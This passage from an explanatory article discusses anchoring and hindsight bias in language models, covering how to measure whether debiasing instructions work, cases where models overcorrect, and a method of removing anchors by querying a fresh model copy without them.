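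The anchoring index can miss the same problem. If a model told to ignore the Ottawa forecasts answered 60 degrees after each one, the gap would be zero and the instruction would seem to have worked perfectly, but the answer would be eight degrees below the 68 it gives without a forecast. A trial of a debiasing instruction should therefore report both the gap between the answers given after high and low anchors and how far those answers are from the ones given without an anchor.

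Models may also overcorrect. In a separate experiment on hindsight, Jhang told models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set this aside and say how likely that outcome had been. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the outcome about two percentage points less likely than when it had not been told, and about four points less likely at a higher reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave lower ratings. Jhang does not attribute this to the instruction alone, because the wording of the question also changed. But when Sonnet was asked the same question without the instruction, its ratings were almost four points higher.

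Christian and Mazor also gave models a tool for blinding themselves. A model could write a new prompt without the unwanted details, send it to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the new prompts, but it failed to use gender-neutral pronouns in a third of them. When the researchers supplied answers from a correctly blinded copy, the models usually adopted them.

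A model that has seen a number cannot reliably work out what it would have answered without it, but another copy of the model can give that answer if the number is left out of its prompt. If deleting the anchor makes the high-anchor and low-anchor prompts identical, any remaining difference between the answers is due to chance. This is true whether or not the model can recognise or report the anchor's influence.

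Deleting the anchor works only if nothing else in the prompt depends on it. In a SynAnchors comparison question, the model's earlier reply of "Higher" would also have to be deleted, because it makes sense only in relation to the anchor. So would a first estimate made after seeing the anchor, or a summary that calls the forecast surprisingly warm.

Deleting a number also requires someone to decide that it is irrelevant. The number of socks in a drawer can be deleted without losing anything useful, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recommends leaving out earlier scores where the workflow allows it. But deleting a good weather forecast removes useful evidence along with the anchoring effect, so it doesn't help a user who wants the model to give the forecast less weight without ignoring it.
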